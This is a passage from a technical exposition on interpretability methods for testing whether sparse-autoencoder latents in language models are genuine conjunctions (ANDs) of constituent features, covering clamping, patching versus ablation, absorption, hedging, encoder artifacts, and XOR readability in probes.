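Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured xINT for pairs of heads. Four S-Inhibition heads steer the model away from the repeated name, and nine earlier heads (duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads) help them locate it. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and an earlier head had a negative xINT, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. Heimersheim and Nanda would call this an AND structure because the later heads depend on the earlier ones, but it might not be one under the stricter definition used for composite latents.

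### A serial chain can look like an AND

Suppose an early layer represents "Paris" (A), a later layer derives "France" (B) from it, and the model's tendency to write "French" depends only on B. Then A affects the output only by causing B.

Removing "France" abolishes the effect on "French". Removing "Paris" does too, because the later layer no longer derives "France" from it. Removing both also abolishes the effect, so the three drops are all 1, as they would be for an AND. An experimenter who lets the model recompute everything after each ablation therefore cannot tell this chain from an AND.

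Clamping can test whether "Paris" affects the output only through "France". The experimenter records the value of "France" in the unedited run, removes "Paris", and writes the recorded value back in. The output returns to its full value if "Paris" acts only through "France", but stays off if the output needs both features.

| Cell | True AND | Chain, by removal | Chain, by insertion | Chain, with B clamped |
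|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without clamping, the chain looks like an AND under removal and like an OR under insertion. Inserting "Paris" into a run with neither constituent also switches on "France", so the cell meant for A alone contains both. Insertion and removal should give the same I once the sign of the removal result is reversed. If they do not, the two sets of edits have not produced the same four cells.

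Clamping also identifies an AND whose constituents are causally linked. If "Paris" causes "France" but the output directly requires both, the output stays at zero when "France" is held on and "Paris" is absent.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a real case that a chain probably explains. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15" with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had described the first few MLP blocks, which process each token separately, as mostly a chain in which each block relies on the ones before it. As expected for a chain, the first block had a negative xINT with each of the next three, between −0.286 and −0.391. The second and third blocks had a positive xINT of 0.216 with each other. Ablating them separately lowered the score by 0.374 and 0.517, while ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so they also partly substitute for each other.

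The same explanation could account for the 36 negative IOI pairs. When the experimenter ablates an induction head, the S-Inhibition heads recompute their outputs from what remains, so part of the damage passes through them. The near-zero denoising effect of L5H5 shows that it depends on something else from the clean run, but not that it depends on any particular S-Inhibition head. An experimenter could test this by ablating L5H5 while clamping all four S-Inhibition heads at their clean outputs. If the ablation then had no effect, L5H5 would matter only through those heads, and the negative xINT would reflect a chain. Clamping only one of the four would still let the effect pass through the other three.

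Path patching can also separate these routes. It sends a changed activation to one chosen component while every other component still receives the old value. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to tell whether one component acts through a second or acts directly while the second only amplifies or dampens its effect. Ordinary patching can give the same result in both cases. The edge removals by Chen and colleagues have a similar advantage, because cutting the edge from one sender leaves the other sender's activation unchanged. A chain between the two senders therefore cannot produce the AND pattern.

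Removing one constituent of a composite latent may also change the other, depending on where the experimenter makes the edit. If "red" and "triangle" are separate directions in the residual stream at the same layer and token, and the encoder reads that same vector, removing one cannot change the other before the encoder reads them. If the experimenter edits "red" several layers earlier, or at a different token, the model may use the edited "red" to compute "triangle" before the encoder reads either. The experimenter then needs to clamp "triangle" so that only "red" changes.

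### When patching and ablation disagree

If noising and denoising swap the same two values of a component, their effects can differ only by the interaction. The effects of patching and zero ablation can also differ because the component's value on the corrupted prompt may not be zero.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows how large this difference can be in a model without any interaction. Suppose a decision score is the sum of two components' contributions, and the model chooses one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. On the first prompt each component contributes 1, for a score of 2. On the second prompt each contributes −0.5, for a score of −1. Patching one component from the first prompt into the second raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and flips the decision. Setting that component to zero instead raises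 the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the decision stays the same.

Patching measures the difference between a component's values on two prompts, and zero ablation measures its level on one prompt. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. In this example, I is exactly zero, even though every patch flips the decision and no single ablation does, which could suggest redundancy. An experimenter therefore should not mix patches and zero ablations when building the four cells.

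A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), measured the disagreement in Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Khemais took five indirect object identification (IOI) prompt pairs and searched 364 attention heads and MLP blocks for up to six whose clean outputs best restored the clean answer. Khemais then set the same components to zero on the clean prompt and compared the two effects.

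| Names in the prompts | Share restored by patching | Gap between patching and ablation | Relative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.124 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.327 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.066 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | not measured |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | not measured |

The gap was large in all five cases, even where patching restored the answer completely. These numbers don't separate the part of the gap due to interactions from the part due to using zero as the replacement value.

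Other comparisons also found that results depend on the type of intervention. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared matched replacement with zero ablation of the same components in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and concluded that the two are not interchangeable. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that one attention head in TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data, had its largest ablation effect at layer 0 and its largest patching effect at layer 6. The direction of patching can matter as much as the replacement value. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that layers 17 to 22 scored highest under denoising, while layers 26 to 35 scored highest under noising.

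The relative interaction in the Qwen table comes from ablations alone. For one attention head and one MLP block in each circuit that contained both, Khemais took the absolute difference between the joint drop and the sum of the single drops, then divided it by the sum of the single drops' absolute values. This measure is 0 for addition and 0.5 for a pure AND. The highest value, 0.327, is closer to an AND, but the measure discards the sign, so partial redundancy could also produce it. For Sarah and Tom, the paper does report the sign, and the joint drop was 0.117 smaller than the sum, as it would be for a weak AND. However, the head is in layer 19 and the MLP block is in layer 22, so a serial chain would explain the result equally well.

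## Choosing the constituents and changing one without the other

Every test so far assumes that the experimenter knows which directions represent "red" and "triangle", but in practice the SAE supplies only the composite latent. The experimenter has to find the constituents, then show that editing one doesn't change the other. If either step fails, the four cells are mislabeled and the interaction contrast measures something other than the interaction between "red" and "triangle".

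### Finding candidates

The simplest method is to run many matched pairs of prompts, such as "a red circle" and "a blue circle", subtract the blue activations from the red ones, and average the differences. This needs no dictionary, but the average includes everything that changed between the prompts. Here it points from blue to red, so adding it to a blue run also removes blue. If the model writes an extra direction only for red triangles, the difference between red and blue triangles includes that direction, and the experimenter would count part of the composite as "red". Using circles instead avoids this.

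A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as whether the text mentions something red, from the activations. Its weights give a direction. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared probes with several kinds of SAE on sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic. In both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the probes tracked the concepts better than the SAEs did until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9, although the probes began to degrade above 0.5. Probes also need labels, and they can pick up information that the model never uses. In Olah's example of one neuron per colored shape, a probe can find "red" even though the code has no such feature.

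Candidates can also come from a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and matched latents across sizes when their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Some latents in a larger SAE matched several in a smaller one, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square". Candidates found this way have their own encoders, but one latent rarely covers a whole concept. Mueller and colleagues found that a probe generally kept improving until it could use about ten latents, so ablating a single "red" latent could leave much of "red" in place.

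Leask and colleagues searched for the parts directly by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the original SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents to describe the original's 49,152 latents, and used about four for each. As a check, they gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

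However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so nearly half of a typical direction may lie outside its proposed parts. Some parts are also odd. Besides "scientist" and "famous person", the list for "Einstein" includes electricity and words that start with a capital E, and the list for the Android operating system includes Californian cities. The method uses only the geometry of the decoder, so it can't show whether later layers use these parts. A meta-SAE is itself an SAE, so its training also rewards merging features that often occur together.

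A direction that is easy to decompose may still be worth representing with its own latent. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together, penalizing the SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could rebuild. In GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5 percent, but the strongest penalty increased it. Levinson attributes the increase to too strong a penalty separating directions even when their shared geometry reflects real structure in the data. Levinson also says that a latent for "Einstein" may be a good use of a latent.

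### The basis objection

All of these methods can return "red" and "triangle", but a vector can be split into parts in more than one way. The sum and difference of these two directions span the same plane as the directions themselves, so someone could call the sum a basic feature and "red" a composite of the sum and the difference.

This problem arose in a 2024 toy experiment that Leask and colleagues cite as earlier work on composite latents. The experiment had four features in two groups, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other, like two colors and two shapes. Every input contained one feature from each group, and a small network compressed it to two numbers. The network stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along the other. The SAEs trained on these numbers mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for pairs such as x₂ with y₁.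 Only one of five SAEs with the same settings learned any of the original features.

Commenters replied that the SAE is never given the original axes, so nothing in its training data marks them as the true ones. One argued that the data even favored the diagonals. In the first version of the experiment, both features in an input had the same strength, so every point lay exactly on a diagonal. The author agreed and conceded that the data's actual features were not the intended ones, so the SAEs had not really learned composites.

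In a second version, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. The commenter explained this by calling the diagonals the principal directions of the data. Points spread evenly over a square actually have the same variance in every direction, but the L1 penalty is still lower with the diagonals. An input with strengths a and b has a total activation of a + b with the original features, which averages 1. With the diagonals, the total is √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages about 0.94.

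The balance changes when features also occur alone. An input with one feature costs 0.5 on average with the original features and 0.71 with the diagonals. If a share q of the inputs contains a single feature, the average costs are

original features: 1 − 0.5q

diagonals: 0.943 − 0.236q

The original features therefore give a lower loss once q exceeds about 22 percent. The author also trained SAEs on data in which 75 percent of the inputs had a single feature. More of these SAEs found the original features, but many still did not, so training does not always reach the dictionary with the lower loss.

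### Evidence that the parts are real

"Red" and "triangle" each occur without the other, which is one kind of evidence that they are the parts. Text contains red cars and blue triangles, and a dictionary of sums and differences of the two features describes these inefficiently. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a few examples of one without the other are enough in theory.

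Each constituent should also have an effect of its own. This effect can be on a different output from the AND's, which neither constituent of a true AND changes alone. Inserting "red" into a sentence about a circle should make the model more likely to answer "red" when asked for the color, even if it doesn't change the probability of "warning". Inserting "triangle" should change the answer to a question about the number of sides. A latent that activates when a concept occurs in the input may not have such an effect. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output.

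Together, the two tests answer the basis objection for practical purposes. If only the original pair passes both, the experimenter has a reason independent of the SAE to call "red" and "triangle" the parts, even though their sum is still a legitimate direction.

### Overlapping directions

Even with the right constituents, editing one can damage the composite. Let a be a unit vector for "red" and c a unit vector for the composite, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Ignoring "triangle", suppose the activation is a + c, so both are present at strength one. A probe for "red" that projects onto a then gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and projecting onto c also gives 1.5.

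| Edit | What remains | Reading along a | Reading along c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a + c | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Subtract a | c | 0.5 | 1 |
| Project out a | c − 0.5a | 0 | 0.75 |
| Subtract a − 0.5c | 1.5c | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Subtracting the "red" direction a leaves the composite direction c intact, but the probe for "red" still reads 0.5 because c points partly towards a. Projecting out a sets that reading to zero by removing 1.5a, of which 0.5a came from the composite. This lowers the composite's own contribution to the reading along c from 1 to 0.75. If the model's behavior depends on the reading along c, the output drops by more than "red" itself contributed, so the latent seems more dependent on "red" than it is.

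The last edit in the table changes only the part of "red" perpendicular to c, so the reading along c stays at 1.5. This keeps the composite fixed when the outcome is the model's behavior. But if the encoder reads along c, the edit is useless for testing the latent's own activation, because that activation cannot change, whatever the latent represents.

Overlap between the latent and its constituents can be genuine rather than contamination. If the latent is only an equal-weight sum of perpendicular "red" and "triangle" directions, its cosine with each is 0.71, and removing "red" should remove part of it. The experimenter should report the cosines and compare the results of the subtraction and the projection. If the two lead to different conclusions, the result depends on how the edit divides the shared part.

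### Absorption and hedging

A latent can also be inactive when its constituent is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words and found a latent that was active on most words starting with S. It was not active on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe detected the S. A separate latent for "short" was active instead and carried the information about the S. They call this absorption.

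The cause is the same incentive that produces merged latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE that adds the "starts with S" direction to its "short" latent can leave the general "starts with S" latent off and activate one fewer latent. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

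When a "red triangle" latent carries both "red" and "triangle", the separate latents for those two features may both be inactive on red triangles. Ablating either or both then changes nothing, because their activations are already zero, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither constituent matters. If only the "red" latent is inactive, "triangle" appears to be sufficient on its own. Editing a direction found with a probe or matched prompts avoids this problem because it does not depend on the constituent's latent being active.

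The "short" latent also shows that a small overlap can matter. Its cosine with the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's answer. When Chanin and colleagues projected the probe direction out of the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a noticeable effect. An experimenter therefore has to multiply the cosine by the activation before dismissing an overlap.

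Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. A narrower SAE is not a safe alternative, because it suffers from hedging, described in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). An SAE with too few latents to represent two correlated features separately can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of one feature into the latent for the other. In one toy experiment, the SAE had a single latent, and the second feature was present in 20 percent of the cases where the first was, and never without it. The latent's cosine similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the first. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second.

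In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, hedging was worst at 4,096 latents or fewer, but persisted even at 65,536. This is a problem for constituents taken from a smaller dictionary, because its "red" latent may contain some of the "triangle" feature, particularly if the training text often mentions warning signs.

Hedging can make a pure AND look like a partial sum. Suppose the response is the product of the two doses, and each latent adds a quarter dose of the other constituent. Inserting "red" alone gives a dose of 1 for red and 0.25 for triangle, so the response is 0.25 instead of 0. Inserting "triangle" alone also gives a response of 0.25. Inserting both gives doses of 1.25 each and a response of 1.56. The interaction contrast is 1.56 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.06, or 68 percent of the joint effect. Without hedging, it would be 100 percent.

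### What to put in place of a constituent

To remove a constituent, the experimenter also needs a value that represents its absence. Zero is reasonable for an SAE latent, which is off on most prompts, but usually not for a probe direction. Suppose the average projection on the "red" direction is 8 for red shapes and 3 for other shapes. Setting the projection to 0 then goes below the level for "absent", to a value that may not occur in practice. The mean over prompts without anything red is a better choice. The mean over all prompts includes the red ones, so it lies between present and absent.

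The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the loss of accuracy from zero and mean ablation of the same units. The correlation between the two losses was at least 0.988 in five model families whose mean activations were close to zero, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero.

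*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's value with the constant that minimizes the model's loss. This suits measuring a component's importance, but the constant need not correspond to any particular color. For the four cells, resampling from matched prompts is usually best. Replacing the "red" projection with its value in "a blue triangle" gives a value the model actually produces, and repeating this with green and yellow triangles shows whether the choice of color matters.

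The standard edits leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If the experimenter passes on only the SAE's reconstruction, the model's output changes even without an edit. Levinson's ordinary SAE raised GPT-2 large's loss by 2.5 percent in this way. Mueller and colleagues, and Chanin and colleagues in their absorption study, therefore add the original error, x − x̂, back after the edit. Any change in the output then comes from the edit, but the error may itself contain some "red", which survives the ablation of every "red" latent. A probe on the edited activation can detect this remaining "red".

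### Activations that no prompt would produce

Values that are each realistic can form an unrealistic combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r centered at the origin, which includes the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is √2 r from the center. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The paper also measures shifts away from natural activations for patching along an average difference, for SAE reconstructions and for a patching method that learns its directions.

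Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a pathway that ordinary text never uses, and the edit can then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them.

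On a pronoun task, the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one scored only 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway, below the 0.5 expected from chance. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting later neurons to their range in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

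In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but the same check caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which only the combination was unnatural. Inserting "red" and "triangle" together could create such a case. The experimenter should therefore compare the edited run with a run on a natural prompt for the same cell, where one exists. For example, a blue-circle run with "red" inserted in place of "blue" should behave like a run on "a red circle".

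### Probing the other constituent

After changing "red", the experimenter should confirm that the output of a probe for "red" changes as intended and that the output of a probe for "triangle" does not, which would detect much of this contamination. Mueller and colleagues ran a similar test on SAE latents, steering the latent most correlated with one concept and using probes at the final layer to measure the effect on all the others. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in unrelated ones. For standard SAEs with weakly correlated concepts, it averaged 0.29 in Pythia-70M and 0.25 in Gemma-2-2B. Because the denominator adds up several concepts, the intended one may still have changed the most, but the side effects were large. The same latents had looked well separated when the researchers only observed their activations.

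These latents also had almost perfectly additive effects when steered in pairs, so an interaction of zero does not show that the constituents were clean.

The experimenter should train the "red" and "triangle" probes on equal numbers of red triangles, red circles, blue triangles and blue circles. If most of the red things in the training data are triangles, the "triangle" probe will partly measure "red", and its score will change even when an edit changes only "red". The experimenter can compare any such change with the natural gap in the probe's score between triangles and circles. If changing "red" moves the "triangle" score by 5 percent of that gap, the leak is probably too small to create an AND, unless the response has a sharp threshold nearby. If the score moves by 50 percent, the condition meant to add only "red" also adds half of the normal difference between a circle and a triangle.

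The probe should be applied both at the edited layer and several layers later. At the edited layer, the change in the probe's output follows directly from the overlap between the edit and the probe's weights, so it tests the choice of direction. A later probe can also detect whether changing "red" affects "triangle" through the layers in between. If only the later probe's output changes, the direction may be fine, and the remedy is to clamp "triangle".

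## When the latent behaves as an AND and the model does not

An SAE's encoder can produce an AND even if the model only adds "red" and "triangle". Suppose the model's activation at some layer is

h = A d_A + B d_B

where d_A and d_B are perpendicular unit directions for "red" and "triangle", and A and B are 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A latent reads both directions with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1:

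f = ReLU((d_A + d_B)·h − 1) = ReLU(A + B − 1)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the four cells are 0, 0, 0 and 1. With a bias of 0, the cells would be 0, 1, 1 and 2, giving I = 0. The model's activations are identical in both cases, so the AND comes entirely from the SAE.

Some encoders do this without a negative bias. A JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) points out that turning on a new latent therefore forces another one off. Suppose k is 1, the dictionary also has separate "red" and "triangle" latents, and every latent's encoder direction has length 1. On a red circle, the "red" latent scores 1 and the composite latent 0.71, so the composite is off. On a red triangle, the composite scores 1.41, higher than either separate latent,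 so it is on.

| Encoder of the composite latent | Neither | Red only | Triangle only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1, bias −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights 1, bias 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weights 1, bias 0, jump threshold 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights 0.71, bias 0, only the strongest latent stays on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

An experimenter can detect the artifact by recording the latent's pre-activation, which is the encoder's weighted sum before any threshold or competition. Its values in the top row are −1, 0, 0 and 1, so its interaction contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. If the pre-activation is additive and the activation is not, the interaction comes from the encoder.

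If the experimenter adds "red" and "triangle" directly to the vector that the encoder reads, their effects on that vector are additive by construction. Any interaction in the latent then comes from the encoder, even if the model does compute a conjunction on real text. To test the model, the experimenter has to take the four activations from four prompts, or edit an earlier layer so that the layers between the edit and the encoder can respond to the combination.

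### How latents respond to combined features

Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations that were sums of known feature directions, so the data contained no conjunctions. In the smallest version, the activations had 50 dimensions and 10, 50 or 100 features, each present independently with probability 0.2. They compared the latents active on a pair of features with those active on either feature alone.

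The experiment measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the pair's active latents that were also active on at least one of the features alone. Recall is the share of the single-feature latents that stayed active on the pair. A latent that is active on the pair but on neither feature alone behaves as an AND, even though the encoder's input is only the sum of the two features. Lower precision means that more of the pair's active latents follow this pattern.

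Precision and recall were mostly between 0.8 and 1. In narrow SAEs, recall fell while precision stayed close to 1, so some expected latents failed to activate on the pair but unexpected ones rarely activated. Results were worse with feature directions from an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 270M. In that setting, SAEs with around 200 latents both missed expected latents and activated unexpected ones.

This suggests that accidental ANDs are uncommon in wide SAEs, at least for features that occur independently. Bolik and colleagues did not test features that often occur together, which an SAE would probably merge more often.

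In real language models, the set of active latents was far less stable. Bolik and colleagues compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", and recorded the latents active on the noun. Adding one to five adjectives typically turned off 20 to 60 percent of the noun's latents, and more adjectives turned off more of them. If latents simply combined, "yellow" would add some and leave the "shovel" latents on. The pattern held in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

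Absorption probably isn't the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost latents at similar rates. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that overlap between directions can explain losses this large. In Gemma 3 270M, they found that about 80 percent of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one.

A truth table that records only "on" or "off" can mislead when a latent's pre-activation is close to its threshold. If the pre-activation is −0.05 with one constituent and 0.05 with both, the table will show a perfect AND. Each cell should therefore record the size of the activation and its distance from the threshold.

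### The interaction vector

The interaction contrast also works on whole activation vectors. Let h00, h10, h01 and h11 be the model's activations in the four cells. The interaction vector is

v = h11 − h10 − h01 + h00

If the model only adds the two directions, v = (d_A + d_B) − d_A − d_B + 0 = 0. For any weights w, the interaction contrast of the weighted sum w·h is w·v, so the pre-activation can reveal an encoder artifact. But w·v can be zero even when v is not, if the encoder's weights are perpendicular to v, so the experimenter should compute v itself.

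A name gives an example of a nonzero v. Suppose A is the first name "Michael", B is the last name "Jordan", and a layer writes a "basketball" direction d_C with strength 0.5 only when they occur together. Then

h11 = d_A + d_B + 0.5 d_C

v = 0.5 d_C

A latent that reads d_C and has no bias now has the values 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 in the four cells. It is an AND, and the encoder's threshold did not cause this.

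The direction of v matters as well as its length. Suppose an attention head carries both features forward but must divide its attention between them, so each arrives at 0.8 of its usual strength when both are present. Then v = −0.2 d_A − 0.2 d_B, which is nonzero even though the model has added no new direction for the pair. A component of v outside the plane spanned by d_A and d_B is better evidence of a conjunction.

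An experimenter can now look for an interaction in the latent's activation, in the model's activation at the same layer, and in the model's behavior. The latent can be an AND in all four of these cases:

| Case | Interaction vector | Behavior | Behavior after removing v |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder made the AND | Zero | Adds | No change |
| A later layer computes the AND | Zero | AND | No change |
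| The model represents the AND but doesn't use it | Nonzero | Adds | No change |
| The model represents and uses the AND | Nonzero | AND | The AND disappears |

The table assumes that the measure of behavior does not itself have a threshold, which could create an interaction of its own.

### Why a probe gets AND for free but not XOR

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" as on-off features that add, the sum is 0 when neither is present, 1 when only one is, and 2 when both are. A threshold of 1.5 picks out red triangles, and a threshold of 0.5 picks out everything that is red or a triangle. A probe can therefore find both the AND and the OR of any two features represented this way, so a successful "red triangle" probe is not evidence that the model computed a conjunction.

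If activations are additive, however, no threshold on the probe's scores can compute XOR. The scores for "red circle" and "blue triangle" would both have to be above the threshold, and those for "blue circle" and "red triangle" both below it. But the two pairs of scores have the same total, because each total contains red once and triangle once.

The same arithmetic applies to names. If the activations for first and last names simply add, a probe can't score Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan high on "basketball" and Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan low. A model that correctly identifies which of these men play basketball has to combine the first and last names nonlinearly somewhere.

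Whether a linear probe can read an AND that the model has not computed depends on how accurate the reading must be. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish a weak form of linear representation, in which some threshold separates the cases, from a stricter one, in which the weighted sum must be within ε of the correct 0 or 1. On additive activations, the best weighted sum for AND gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 separates these correctly, but each value is off by 0.25. A probe that gets closer than this in all four cases is evidence of a nonzero interaction vector.

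Getting an AND from a threshold on the sum of two features also depends on each feature being close to fully on or off. Suppose a feature counts as present when its strength is above 0.5. Two features at 0.6 are both present and add up to 1.2. Features at 1 and 0.4 add up to 1.4, but only one is present, so any threshold that accepts the first pair also accepts the second.

Hänni and colleagues refer to a 2024 experiment in which Sam Marks found XORs that a linear probe should not have been able to read. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, some negated, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B could classify with perfect or almost perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "is negated" was true. If the features had simply added, a probe could have reached about 75 percent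 accuracy by using OR. Marks had expected the experiment to fail because the model has no obvious use for this XOR. Every other pair of features tested gave the same result.

These probes imply that v was not zero, even for unrelated features, but v can be very small. If the layer writes 0.1 d_C when both features are present, a probe can compute XOR as A + B − 20 (d_C·h), which gives 0 for neither feature, 1 for either one alone, and 2 − 2 = 0 for both. The large weight of 20 makes the probe sensitive to noise along d_C. The XOR in Marks's data was faint in a similar way. "Is negated" and "starts with Alice" stood out in the first and third principal components, which are among the directions along which the activations varied most, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth component onwards.

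A model may contain such XORs because they are useful or because they are side effects of other computations. They could be useful if the model computes many combinations early, before it is clear which ones it will need. Combinations with negation might be especially useful, since negation changes the meaning of much else in a sentence. They could be side effects if features that share attention heads or neurons change each other slightly, because a probe can pick up the systematic part of this change. Marks leaned towards a version of the second explanation, in which the probe combines weak signals from many other features that the model does use.

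The evidence is mixed on whether XORs become readable by pure chance. The XOR result disappeared when Marks shuffled the model's weights, but another researcher got readable XORs from random layers with redundant inputs. Either way, the model can't make every XOR readable. A theorem by Forster implies that reading the XORs of all subsets of n features takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is about 5,800, more than the 5,120 in Llama-2-13B.

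Almost any two features are therefore likely to interact somewhat. The length of v for "red" paired with unrelated features, such as whether the text starts with "Alice", is a useful baseline. If v for "red" and "triangle" is no longer than this baseline, it is weak evidence that the model represents red triangles as such.

### How one layer can compute many ANDs

A model might also compute large numbers of conjunctions at once. The simplest way is to give each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(A + B − 1). With 1,000 features this takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can manage with far fewer if only a few features are present at a time:

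1. Connect each neuron to a small random subset of the features with weights of 1, and give it a bias of −1. It is then on whenever at least two features in its subset are present.
2. To read the AND of "red" and "triangle", average the neurons that are connected to both.
3. When both features are present, all of these neurons are on. When only "red" is present, a neuron is on only if its subset happens to contain another feature that is present, which is rare, so the average stays close to zero.

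The layer needs on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons to keep the error below ε for every pair of m features. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this holds when m is large and the number of features present is fixed. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly with √m instead, and the inputs need a specially constructed encoding.

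The reduction in neurons appears only when there are many features. For m = 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ is about 5 million, ten times the number of neurons in the simple design, unless the constant in the bound is small. Computing conjunctions also takes many more neurons than storing them. In the setting of *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), a layer can compute m pairwise ANDs with about √m log m neurons, while representing m features can take as few as log m.

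Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on this task to see whether it would find the sparse construction. The network had 100 inputs, of which exactly three were on at a time, and 1,000 neurons followed by a linear readout for every pair. It learned a dense solution in which every neuron contributed to every AND. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring noise from the other inputs, they respond as follows:

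| Weights on red and triangle | Neither | Red only | Triangle only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The readout adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts the others, and multiplies the result by 4. This gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The neurons that respond most strongly to the pair just add the two inputs, and most of the interaction comes from neurons that one of the inputs switches off. An experimenter would miss this AND by looking at individual neurons, but would find it in the interaction vector.

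Newgas found that the network did not always learn an AND. When ten or more inputs were on at a time, particularly with no more neurons than inputs, it often output about 0.4 for each input that was on. The four cells are then 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so the response is purely additive even though the task was AND. The training loss gave equal weight to the cases with neither, one and both inputs on, and under that weighting 0.4 per input is the best value for a simple sum.

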